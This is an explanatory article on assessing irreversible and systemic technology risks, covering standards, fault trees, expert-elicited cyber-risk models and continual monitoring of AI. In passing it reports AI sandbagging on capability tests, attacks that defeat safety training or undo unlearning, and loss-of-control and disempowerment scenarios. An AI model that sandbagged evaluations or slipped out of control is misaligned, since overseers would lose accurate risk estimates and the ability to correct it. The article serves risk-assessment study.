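# Risk Assessment for Irreversible and Systemic Technology Risks, Including Catastrophic AI

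## How standard risk assessment works and where it stops fitting

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong in an activity, how likely that is and how bad it would be, and then deciding whether to accept the risk. Factories, airlines, hospitals and banks all do it, mostly with methods that suit harms a company can pay for and learn from. Some technologies can cause worse harm, which may be irreversible or systemic. Harm is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state at any realistic cost or within any relevant time. Systemic risk arises from, or spreads through, the connections between organisations. (EU law uses the phrase more broadly, for large-scale risks from the most capable AI models.) Nuclear power, particle colliders, biotechnology and climate change raised these problems first, and advanced AI is now the main case. Most methods for assessing such risks are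 modified versions of the ordinary one, so it is important to understand how the ordinary method works and which unstated conditions it depends on.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

Quantitative work still rests on a definition that came out of nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? The analyst writes the answers as rows of a table. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole table:

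R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, uses the same definition more than forty years later. It distinguishes risk from hazard, which is only a source of possible harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the *Queen Elizabeth*.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because multiplying can give a rare disaster and a steady minor loss the same score. A 1% chance of losing 1 million and a certain loss of 10,000 both come to 10,000. They kept the two quantities separate by using a risk curve, which shows the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The analyst is usually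 unsure of the probabilities as well, so Kaplan and Garrick drew a family of curves instead of one. The family is based on a thought experiment in which the activity is run many times, and the analyst is uncertain how often each scenario would occur.

No such table is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear accidents from 1975, objected that the scenarios nobody had thought of worried them more than the listed ones. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row called "other" for the unlisted scenarios. None of these has happened in all the years of operation so far, and analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to estimate from that record how likely such a scenario is. Kaplan and Garrick also pointed out that every alternative to reactors has unlisted scenarios of its own, so incompleteness alone cannot settle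 the choice. That argument is fair when people can undo either option, but weaker when they can undo only one.

### The cycle and its tools

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a short guideline from the International Organization for Standardization that goes by the number ISO 31000, sets out the usual procedure as a loop:

1. Scope and criteria: the organisation decides what the exercise covers and how much risk, of what type, it may take relative to its objectives.
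2. Identification: it finds and describes the risks, including those whose sources it does not control.
3. Analysis: it estimates likelihood and consequences, and checks how well existing controls work.
4. Evaluation: it compares the result with the criteria and decides whether to act, study further, or rethink the objectives.
5. Treatment: it avoids the activity, removes the source, changes the likelihood or the consequences, shares the risk through contracts or insurance, or knowingly keeps it.
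6. Review: it monitors every stage and goes round again if the residual risk, what remains after treatment, is still too high.

Each risk has an owner, who is accountable for it and has the authority to manage it. ISO offers the guideline as good practice, and organisations cannot get a certificate for following it. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it for revision.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is for committees that write product safety standards. It counts only harm to people, property or the environment, whereas ISO 31000 counts both good and bad effects on an organisation's objectives. Guide 51 treats risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. It sets the goal of the loop as "tolerable risk", the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Among treatments, it puts inherently safe design first, guards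 and protective devices second, and information for users last, because guards fail or people get round them and users may not read the instructions.

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the ISO 31000 loop to AI and adds sources of risk such as poor transparency and complex environments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems, built for one kind of task. In the United States, the reference is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has four functions. "Govern" applies across the other three, of which "map" corresponds roughly to scope and identification, "measure" to analysis, and "manage" to evaluation and treatment. NIST is revising the framework.

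For the evaluation step, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a priority in each cell. A matrix is quick to use but can mislead badly. For example, a two-by-two grid might cover yearly likelihoods from 0 to 100% and losses from 0 to 1 million, with each scale split at the midpoint. A hazard with a 70% chance of losing 50,000 is rated "medium" because its likelihood is high, while one with a 40% chance of losing 350,000 is rated "low". Yet the average yearly loss is 35,000 for the first and 140,000 for the second. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such reversals are a mathematical property of the tool. When the more severe events are also the rarer ones, as with catastrophic risks, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random. Cox also found that a matrix may give identical ratings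 to very different risks. If the top severity band begins at 1 million and has no upper limit, losses of 1 million and 1 billion fall in the same band.

A better-drawn risk matrix helps readers up to a point. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a test in which members of the public compared risks on a redesigned grid, with cells that grow as the risk rises. They got 11 of 18 questions right. The UK government used that shape in its 2020 National Risk Register.

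In Britain, the usual test of whether a risk has been reduced enough is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which goes back to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An employer must reduce a risk unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, so the test deliberately favours safety. The British safety regulator applies ALARP within a wider scheme. Some risks are too great to accept whatever the benefit, and some are so small that the regulator would not usually ask for further reductions. Between these, an activity may go on if its operator keeps the risk ALARP. Kaplan and Garrick distrusted the idea of an acceptable level of risk. They argued that people accept an option as a whole, with its risks, costs and benefits, and that a risk that was acceptable stops being so once somebody finds a cheap way to lower it.

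### A fire that a company can afford

A plant with a 1% chance each year of a fire that costs 1 million has an expected loss of 10,000 a year. An insurer that covers 1,000 such plants expects ten fires a year, and if the fires are independent, the count will fall between 4 and 16 in roughly 19 years out of 20. The insurer can charge each plant somewhat more than 10,000, hold a reserve for bad years and stay in business. The average is a good guide here because, as *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* explains, the total over many separate projects tends to be close to its expected value.

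Treating the risk is just as manageable. A sprinkler system that halves the chance of fire saves 5,000 a year on average, so the company should buy it if it costs 4,000 a year. At 8,000 it would fail a plain cost-benefit test. But if the million stood for injuries to workers, ALARP would probably still require it, because 8,000 is not grossly out of proportion to 5,000. At 500,000 neither test would require it. If a fire does happen, the company rebuilds, investigators trace the cause to a valve, and other plants replace theirs, which lowers everyone's chance of fire the next year.

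This approach depends on several conditions that hold for the plant. Engineers can list the ways it could fail because plants have failed before. The loss is limited, and money can compensate for it. After a fire, the company can change its decision and use what it learned to make better ones. The company that decides whether to install sprinklers also owns the plant, controls the valves and bears the loss if it goes without them.

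### Which assumptions fail, and why

A tipping threshold is a point past which a small further change causes a large and lasting one, and usually nobody knows where it lies. This undermines both the list of failures and the use of experience to fill it in, because every observation so far comes from before the threshold. Kaplan and Garrick count the fact that nothing in the "other" row has happened yet as evidence about that row. That evidence is strong when next year will resemble last year, but much weaker when each year pushes the system further than the one before. Twenty years of carrying ten-tonne lorries is little evidence that a bridge can carry forty-tonne ones. Moving in small steps does not help much either if the damage gives no proportionate warning. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and that this can be a problem when the consequences are severe.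 It advises using several techniques together, which may improve the estimate but cannot supply the missing observations.

Standard risk assessment treats irreversibility as a grade of severity. The *Risk Lexicon* from OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, describes a scheme with four categories of injury, which depend partly on whether the victim can recover. This works for one person's injury, because hospitals, courts and manufacturers keep working and the next product is safer. When an irreversible loss falls on a whole society, it cannot be repaired, and review comes too late to change anything. There may also be nobody outside the society to pay, in which case insurance and risk sharing are no longer available as treatments. The remaining options are to avoid the activity, remove the source of the risk, lower its likelihood or limit the damage beforehand.

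It also changes the arithmetic of repeated exposure. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* in each period, the chance of getting through one period is 1 − *p*, and of getting through *n* of them (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 50 years, this comes to about 39%. The figure is the same for the factory fire, but it matters little there because the company survives however many fires it has. The company expects to pay 500,000 over the 50 years and has about a 9% chance of two or more fires. If the loss ends everything, 39% is the chance of not surviving the 50 years, and there is no later period in which to average out the loss. An assessor who looks at one year at a time may accept the 1% risk every year without ever considering whether 39% is tolerable. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.1% lowers the fifty-year figure to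 about 5%.

The formula assumes that *p* stays constant and that each period is independent. If the yearly chance changes, the analyst multiplies the survival probabilities for each year instead. In that setting, *p* is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Uncertainty about *p* also affects the result. If *p* is equally likely to be zero or 2%, its average is still 1%, but the fifty-year chance is about 32%. This is lower than 39% because there is a 50% chance that there is no danger, but it is still far higher than the 1% average would suggest.

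When a risk spreads across organisations, the organisation that owns it is no longer the one that bears all the losses and holds all the controls. ISO defines risk management as coordinated activities to direct and control *an organization*, and although it tells that organisation to consider its networks and dependencies, the organisation still sets its own criteria. Suppose the plant's owner has assets of 5 million, and the 1% accident is a leak that does 500 million of damage in the region. The owner can lose at most 5 million, so its expected loss is 50,000 a year, while the total expected loss is 5 million a year. A safeguard that removes the danger for 100,000 a year would prevent far more loss than it costs, but the owner could follow the standard honestly and still reject it, because it costs twice the owner's own expected loss.

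Shared causes also undermine insurance. If all 1,000 plants contain the same faulty valve and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer still expects average claims of 10 million a year, but it now faces a 1% chance each year of a 1 billion bill. Cascades, in which one organisation's failure sets off the next, also extend beyond any single assessment. Current guidance mostly covers risk within one organisation. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October 2026, explains how to use risk registers, which are running lists of known risks, to combine risks from individual systems into a profile of the whole enterprise. It does not combine risks across enterprises.

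### Three meanings of "threshold"

The word "threshold" causes confusion in discussions of AI because it has three meanings. A tipping threshold is a fact about the world, and its location doesn't depend on whether anyone has found it. A risk threshold is a limit that people set on the probability and severity of harm they will accept, such as American aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, such as a certain skill at helping with cyberattacks, that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

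Confusing these thresholds leads to bad inferences. A developer may set a capability threshold well below the level it considers dangerous without knowing where a tipping threshold lies. Staying under a capability threshold also doesn't show that the risk is within a risk threshold, because risk also depends on who uses the model, what tools it has, how well the safeguards work and how strong society's defences are. A test of the model's ability measures none of these.

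### Frontier AI practice against the standards

Ziosi and colleagues compared the standards at each stage of the cycle with what developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, do in practice. They list 39 open problems. In 8, scientists have not agreed on a method. In 18, AI practice departs from established risk management or strains its methods. In 12, there is agreement on what to do, but organisations fall short in doing it. One has no label. By this count, the most common problem is a poor fit between AI practice and the older framework. The count is only a rough guide, since they offer the list as illustrative and warn that a stage with few listed problems may be poorly understood.

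Standard risk assessment starts to fit AI poorly at the planning stage, when an organisation sets its risk criteria. Safety-critical industries define these by the likelihood and severity of harm, while AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy. Many developers also judge marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what already exists, but their baselines differ: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model, or a competitor's. If every company compares its model with the latest ones on the market, each may correctly find that it adds little risk while total risk rises.

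Risk identification usually focuses on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and looks less systematically at how people deploy them. Established techniques for finding hazards assume a bounded system that behaves predictably. Incident databases could fill some of the gaps, but most rely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that drew publicity, and they cannot include harms that have not yet happened. Many of the safeguards are also new, and there is little record of how often they fail.

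To analyze risk, developers rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues stress that these tests do not measure risk by themselves. The tests may also understate a model's ability if the tester gives it fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. To estimate the likelihood of harm from a test result, analysts must model the steps in between, as nuclear engineers do with fault and event trees. Such risk models are at an early stage for AI, and analysts have no relevant history on which to base models of losing control over an AI system.

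Problems in the earlier steps of risk assessment carry over into evaluation. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others require stronger safeguards, and outsiders struggle to compare the two approaches. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for testing errors, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people defeat, but developers often leave it out. They also tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, without a rule for combining cyberattacks, biological weapons and the slow erosion of trust into one judgement about the model. Outsiders see even less of how companies decide to use a model internally, although the most advanced systems are often used there first.

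Guide 51's order of safeguards is hard to follow when mitigating AI risks. The closest AI equivalent of inherently safe design is filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Ziosi and colleagues review evidence that suggests this can work for complex scientific knowledge but works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. "Unlearning" methods try to remove an ability after training, but determined users can often bring it back through clever prompts or further training. Safety training is no more secure. One public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Developers therefore rely on monitors and filters around the model. These are guards in Guide 51's sense, and ISO/IEC ranks guards below safe design because experience shows that even well-designed ones fail.

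## Tracing paths to catastrophe and estimating their probability

Analysts can estimate how often warehouses burn down by counting past fires, but they have no meltdowns to count for a reactor design that has never had one. Instead, they usually use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they split an accident into steps, give each step a probability and combine the probabilities. This helps because the steps are often ordinary events. Pumps fail to start fairly regularly, for example, so engineers have data on pump failures even when they have none on meltdowns.

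*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk assessment needs scenarios to avoid gaps in coverage and estimates to weigh risks against costs and benefits.

### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with an initial failure and traces what could happen next. Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The emergency cooling then either works or fails, and if it fails, the containment building either holds or leaks. If emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100 and containment then fails 1 time in 10, the path from broken pipe to radioactive release has a frequency of 1 in a million per year.

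A fault tree begins with a failure and works backward through its causes. Engineers could use one to find the "1 in 100" for emergency cooling. Say the system has two pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and both draw on one power supply. Cooling fails if both pumps fail (an AND gate) or the power fails (an OR gate joins these two causes). If each pump fails 5% of the time, independently of the other, both fail 0.25% of the time. If the power fails 0.75% of the time, the total comes to just under 1%. About three quarters of the risk comes from the power supply, although it fails much less often than either pump. Adding a second power supply would reduce the risk much more than adding a third pump. Finding such weak points is often more useful to engineers than calculating the total.

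*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system. The study's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The commission then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978, the reviewers endorsed fault and event trees and wanted the regulator to use them more widely. But they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought the team had greatly understated the margins of error.

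Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, that should have produced about one core melt. Five reactors have melted down in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one reactor per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the estimated rate. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives about one per 6,700 reactor-years. If the study's rate were correct, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. The estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors, but three accidents are too few to tell by how much. The comparison is also rough, because the study examined two American plants and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design.

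Later estimates are even harder to check. When the commission repeated the exercise for five American plants in 1990, its estimates of the yearly probability of an accident starting inside the plant ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 3,000. Testing the lowest of these would take hundreds of thousands of reactor-years. An estimate for a single reactor can also miss accidents that affect several reactors at once. At Fukushima, one tsunami cut off the power for cooling at three reactors, much as the shared supply disabled both pumps in the example.

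Regulators do not rely on probability estimates alone. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine such estimates with fixed guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. AI developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees because a model's internal logic is learned in training rather than designed piece by piece.

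### From components to capabilities

The same opacity makes it hard to draw the trees. Engineers can describe a power grid as generators, lines and breakers, model how often each fails and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network has no comparable list of parts. A network's behaviour also changes with further training and new releases, and it may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

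The framework replaces components with "aspects" of an AI system: its capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (the tools and access it has) and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors work through these aspects and consider what harm could follow if the system is good at something or bad at it. They trace paths forward from the aspects and backward from the harms, in effect combining event-tree and fault-tree reasoning. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in a band, record their evidence and assumptions, and use a workbook to combine the results into a report card.

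The bands span orders of magnitude, because there is no failure history from which to calculate exact probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the framework's formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Wide bands avoid false precision, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. An assessor who can only place each of the three factors between 1% and 10% ends up with a product anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. That range may still be good enough to rank risks, but it is a weak basis for saying that one of them is small enough. The framework also assumes that its list of aspects covers the ways a system can cause harm, and that assessors can choose the right band for events nobody has seen. Murray and colleagues object that, in practice,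 such systematic coverage can leave the assessor with an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Trees of any kind work best when harm follows a path with a clear beginning and end. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps paths for six catastrophic risks without giving probabilities. Chin classes a biological or chemical weapon attack as linear in this sense. For risks that involve feedback loops and cascades, Chin recommends other methods, such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for dangerous interactions between parts that may each be working as intended.

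### From a benchmark score to a sum of money

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, model fewer scenarios in more detail. Their method has six steps, which they developed on cyberattacks:

1. They choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, which they cut down by favouring those that are common, plausible and likely to change with AI.
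2. They break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They split the chance of success further, with AND and OR gates.
3. They estimate a baseline without AI, mainly from historical rates and incident reports.
4. They pick indicators of what an AI model can do. For now these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
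5. They ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. They combine the answers in a simulation.

A human still has to check the baseline, and reviewers may approve the numbers without scrutinizing them. Murray and colleagues tested for this by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The check was clever, but it tested only one person.

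In the fifth step, which matters most, experts answer questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if a given coding task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried having a language model simulate the experts.

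For the simulation, they turn each expert's answers about a probability into a Beta distribution. This is a curve between 0 and 1 that can be narrow or wide and can lean to either side, so it can represent a confident guess, a vague one or a lopsided one. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a stretched version called PERT. With lowest value *a*, most likely value *m* and highest value *b*, its mean is

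(a + 4m + b) / 6

A Monte Carlo simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of repetitions, the results form a distribution of expected annual harm. Using one expert for each draw keeps a pessimist's estimates together, which preserves the disagreement between experts.

The spread of results reflects the experts' doubt about average harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues concede that this probably understates the total when rare, enormous losses make up much of it, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. They also leave out the "leak" term that analysts normally add for paths not in the model, so unlisted paths count as impossible and there is no equivalent of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. Both simplifications matter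 more for a catastrophe than for ordinary crime.

The method is also limited for attacks that have never happened. If amateurs never attack uranium-processing plants, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero gives no useful forecast, so the analyst has to justify an absolute number instead. Murray and colleagues think the method could extend to biological weapons and to loss of control, although the baseline works differently for the latter. They do not claim this for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

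### Cyberattacks in numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. It gives the full baseline for one, in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

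| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this type of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom paid per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The estimate of the number of groups starts with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. It includes only those who work in groups of ten, target companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through flaws in public-facing software, which leaves ten groups. Multiplying the probabilities of the technical steps gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. The baseline is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

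That figure could easily be far off. If the 6.4% is held fixed, setting the other factors to their low values gives about $1.7 million a year, and setting them to their high values gives about $2.4 billion. The factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme at once, and the simulation accounts for how likely each combination is. As a rough check, Murray and colleagues scaled the model's ransom income up to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million, so the baseline is at least plausible.

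They then estimated losses at two levels of AI ability. The lower level matched the best benchmark results available in October 2025. The higher level was a model that could solve everything in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Expected losses exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the lower level, and were significantly higher again at the higher level. In the small-company ransomware scenario, the most likely number of groups rose from 10 at baseline to about 12 at the lower level and about 18 at the higher level. Losses rose because AI brought in more attackers in some scenarios and raised the success rate or the damage in others. The lower level is now out of date because stronger models have come out since October 2025.

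The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where estimated losses fell, partly because current AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Part of the fall also looks like an artefact, because the language model that supplied the estimates tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. Under the PERT formula, a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40 give a mean of 13.5. A range from 5 to 15 with the same most likely value gives a mean of 10, which is about a quarter lower.

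A language model playing five different experts supplied the AI-related estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. Nine human experts estimated the small-company ransomware scenario, which allowed a comparison. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times as high. The risk model also makes simplifications that push its estimates up, because it assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and leaves out new defences. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the comparison with human experts supports that advice.

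### When the steps share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers succeed at each one 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time.

Now suppose that one attacker in ten is skilled and succeeds at each step 80% of the time, while the rest succeed about 24.4% of the time. The average per step is still 30%. But the chain now succeeds with probability

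0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.244⁵ ≈ 3.4%

That is 14 times as often, and skilled attackers account for about 98% of the successes. Records of how often each step succeeds would be identical in both cases.

The error comes from using the success rate among all attackers for the later steps, instead of the rate among those who got through the earlier ones. Attackers who get through the first step are more likely to be skilled, so they succeed at the second 39% of the time. Those who get through the first four succeed at the fifth 76% of the time. An expert estimating how often attackers in general succeed at the fifth step would correctly say 30%, but the calculation should use 76%.

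Murray and colleagues partly account for this. Each of their scenarios fixes the type of attacker, which removes part of the variation in skill, and all the estimates depend on the same level of AI ability. They also ask experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. This works if the expert assumes that every earlier step succeeded too. An expert who considers only the previous step would answer 39% each time, and the estimate for the whole chain would be 0.7%, about a fifth of the correct figure. Their models also omit the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

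Dependence can also lower a probability. If an attacker has two alternative routes and each works 30% of the time, independence gives a 51% chance that at least one works. If both routes work for exactly the same attackers, the chance is only 30%. But catastrophes usually require several safeguards to fail together, and in that case assuming independence underestimates the risk. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together 1 time in 1,000 if they are independent, and 1 time in 10 if the same weakness defeats all three.

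A Bayesian network represents such connections directly in a diagram, where each box stands for an event or condition and arrows show what influences what. Each box has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the boxes that point to it. In the example, a box for the attacker's skill would have arrows to all five steps. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from evidence. If an attacker succeeds at four steps, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 10% to 93%. Analysts can use the same calculation to update a risk estimate when new test results or incident reports arrive.

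*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to work out which combinations of AI capabilities and access would raise a risk to an intolerable level. Murray and colleagues also store their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but theirs mostly multiply factors along a fixed path. The 2026 paper proposes a network with many more variables. The proposal is still a research plan, and it is unclear whether one large network or several smaller ones would work better.

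The main practical obstacle is the number of probabilities required. A yes-or-no box with three yes-or-no influences needs 8, and one with ten influences needs 1,024. Few of these would be based on any data, and Jackson and colleagues note that it is hard to get well-calibrated figures from experts. The result also depends on drawing the right arrows. If the network leaves out a shared cause, its result is wrong in the same way as that of simple multiplication.

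Almost every AI risk model depends on capability tests, which may understate what an AI system can do because the testing is weak or because the system performed badly on purpose (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other parameter in a network that included it, since it would lower all the risk estimates at once.

### Catastrophe and failed recovery

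Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the claim that a path ends in catastrophe and the claim that the harm is irreversible as separate claims that need separate evidence. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. An argument that a disaster would cause extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Similarly, an argument that civilisation would collapse irreversibly has to explain why survivors could not restore enough for a viable future.

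In terms of probability, the split looks like this:

P(irreversible loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(recovery fails, given the catastrophe) + P(irreversible loss with no catastrophe first)

If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and recovery then has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 0.1%. Halving either probability halves that figure, so stockpiles and backup systems can reduce the risk of irreversible harm as much as prevention does. But better recovery doesn't reduce the 2% chance of a catastrophe that may kill millions of people, and an assessor who reports only the 0.1% hides that risk.

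The last term covers what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent human disempowerment. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take back control, without any single disaster occurring. An event tree that starts with an accident would miss this path. Delegation does not necessarily lead to disempowerment, since people may keep the power to replace the systems or reverse the arrangement.

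Sienicki and Sienicki point out that prevention and recovery may also depend on the same institutions and infrastructure. Suppose recovery fails after 5% of catastrophes that leave institutions intact and 40% of those that disable them. If three quarters of catastrophes disable institutions, recovery fails about 31% of the time, and the product rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. The record of recovery from past disasters may therefore be a poor guide, because most of them left the rest of the world able to help. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate the probability of extinction, and their split only shows which estimates someone would have to defend.

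### Missing data and missing tests

The EU's code of practice tells developers of the most capable models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no agreement on what that is. Their September 2026 paper builds on a workshop with 22 experts and lists open questions about the structure and scope of risk models, the evidence they use, how to validate them and who should run them. Answering some of these questions requires data that nobody has, while others remain open because of disagreement about concepts or a lack of institutions to do the work.

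The cyberattack models lack good data even though cyberattacks are common. Attackers publish little and mostly mention their successes, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Definitions also vary. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which works out to about 500 a day for each criminal, using Murray and colleagues' estimate of how many were involved. The count therefore probably includes every scan or phishing email. No data connect benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so the method relies on expert judgement. For biological weapons, the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline risk.

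Validating the estimates is harder still, because two groups of estimators may both be wrong even when they agree, reassuring as agreement is. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before "uplift studies", experiments that measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. They also suggest watching crime statistics. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security firms to notice. The absence of a rise would count against the model, but a rise would be harder to interpret, because AI models keep improving while the attack statistics are changing.

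Such tests can check the early steps of a path to catastrophe, such as whether AI helps people write malware or plan an experiment, but not the last steps. Nobody can run a realistic uplift study on a leading state's spies either. A risk model may therefore pass every available test and still be wrong about the steps that turn a serious incident into a catastrophe. Forecasting records offer another check, but they also have limits. Jackson and colleagues think progress depends on combining risk models with independent evaluation, tiered disclosure, and institutions that can keep the models up to date.

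### Estimating risk continually

Most of these methods produce an estimate at one point in time, although AI systems, their users and their surroundings keep changing. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, November 2026) proposes software that monitors a deployed AI system and continually updates an estimate of its risk. The software predicts how the system will interact with its environment and measures how far the actual interaction differs. It then infers whether the difference comes from a lasting change in one of three sources of risk (the data, the hardware or the model) and updates its estimates. If the estimated risk from a source is too high, the software changes how the system uses that source.

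Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm and split it approximately into three parts:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

The total must stay within a fixed budget. Under stated assumptions, they prove results about staying within that budget, false alarms and detection delays. They also give an illustrative example.

CENTRY estimates risk from behaviour without measuring harm or its probability directly, so somebody must first decide how much harm a given pattern of behaviour implies. Banerjee and Raju also say that the three-part split is provisional and that behaviour alone may not reveal the true cause. The three sources exclude human oversight, outside tools and interactions with other AI systems, although users could add them.

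Kaplan and Garrick's objection to averages applies to the use of expected harm for catastrophic risk. Learning from surprise is also a problem, because the software can learn plenty from faults that show up in daily use but almost nothing from a system that behaves normally until it causes a catastrophe. The estimate for such a system depends mainly on what its designers assumed at the start. CENTRY therefore looks better suited to catching a gradual rise in ordinary failures than to estimating the chance of a sudden, unprecedented one.

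## Allowing for errors in the model and failures nobody has listed

An estimate of a catastrophic risk can be wrong because its reasoning contains a mistake, or because the accident could happen in a way nobody thought of. Both problems are most serious when the estimate is tiny. If an analyst calculates a risk of one in a billion, even a slight chance of a mistake can matter far more than the calculated risk.

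### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance also has to cover the case where the argument is flawed. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, then

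P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

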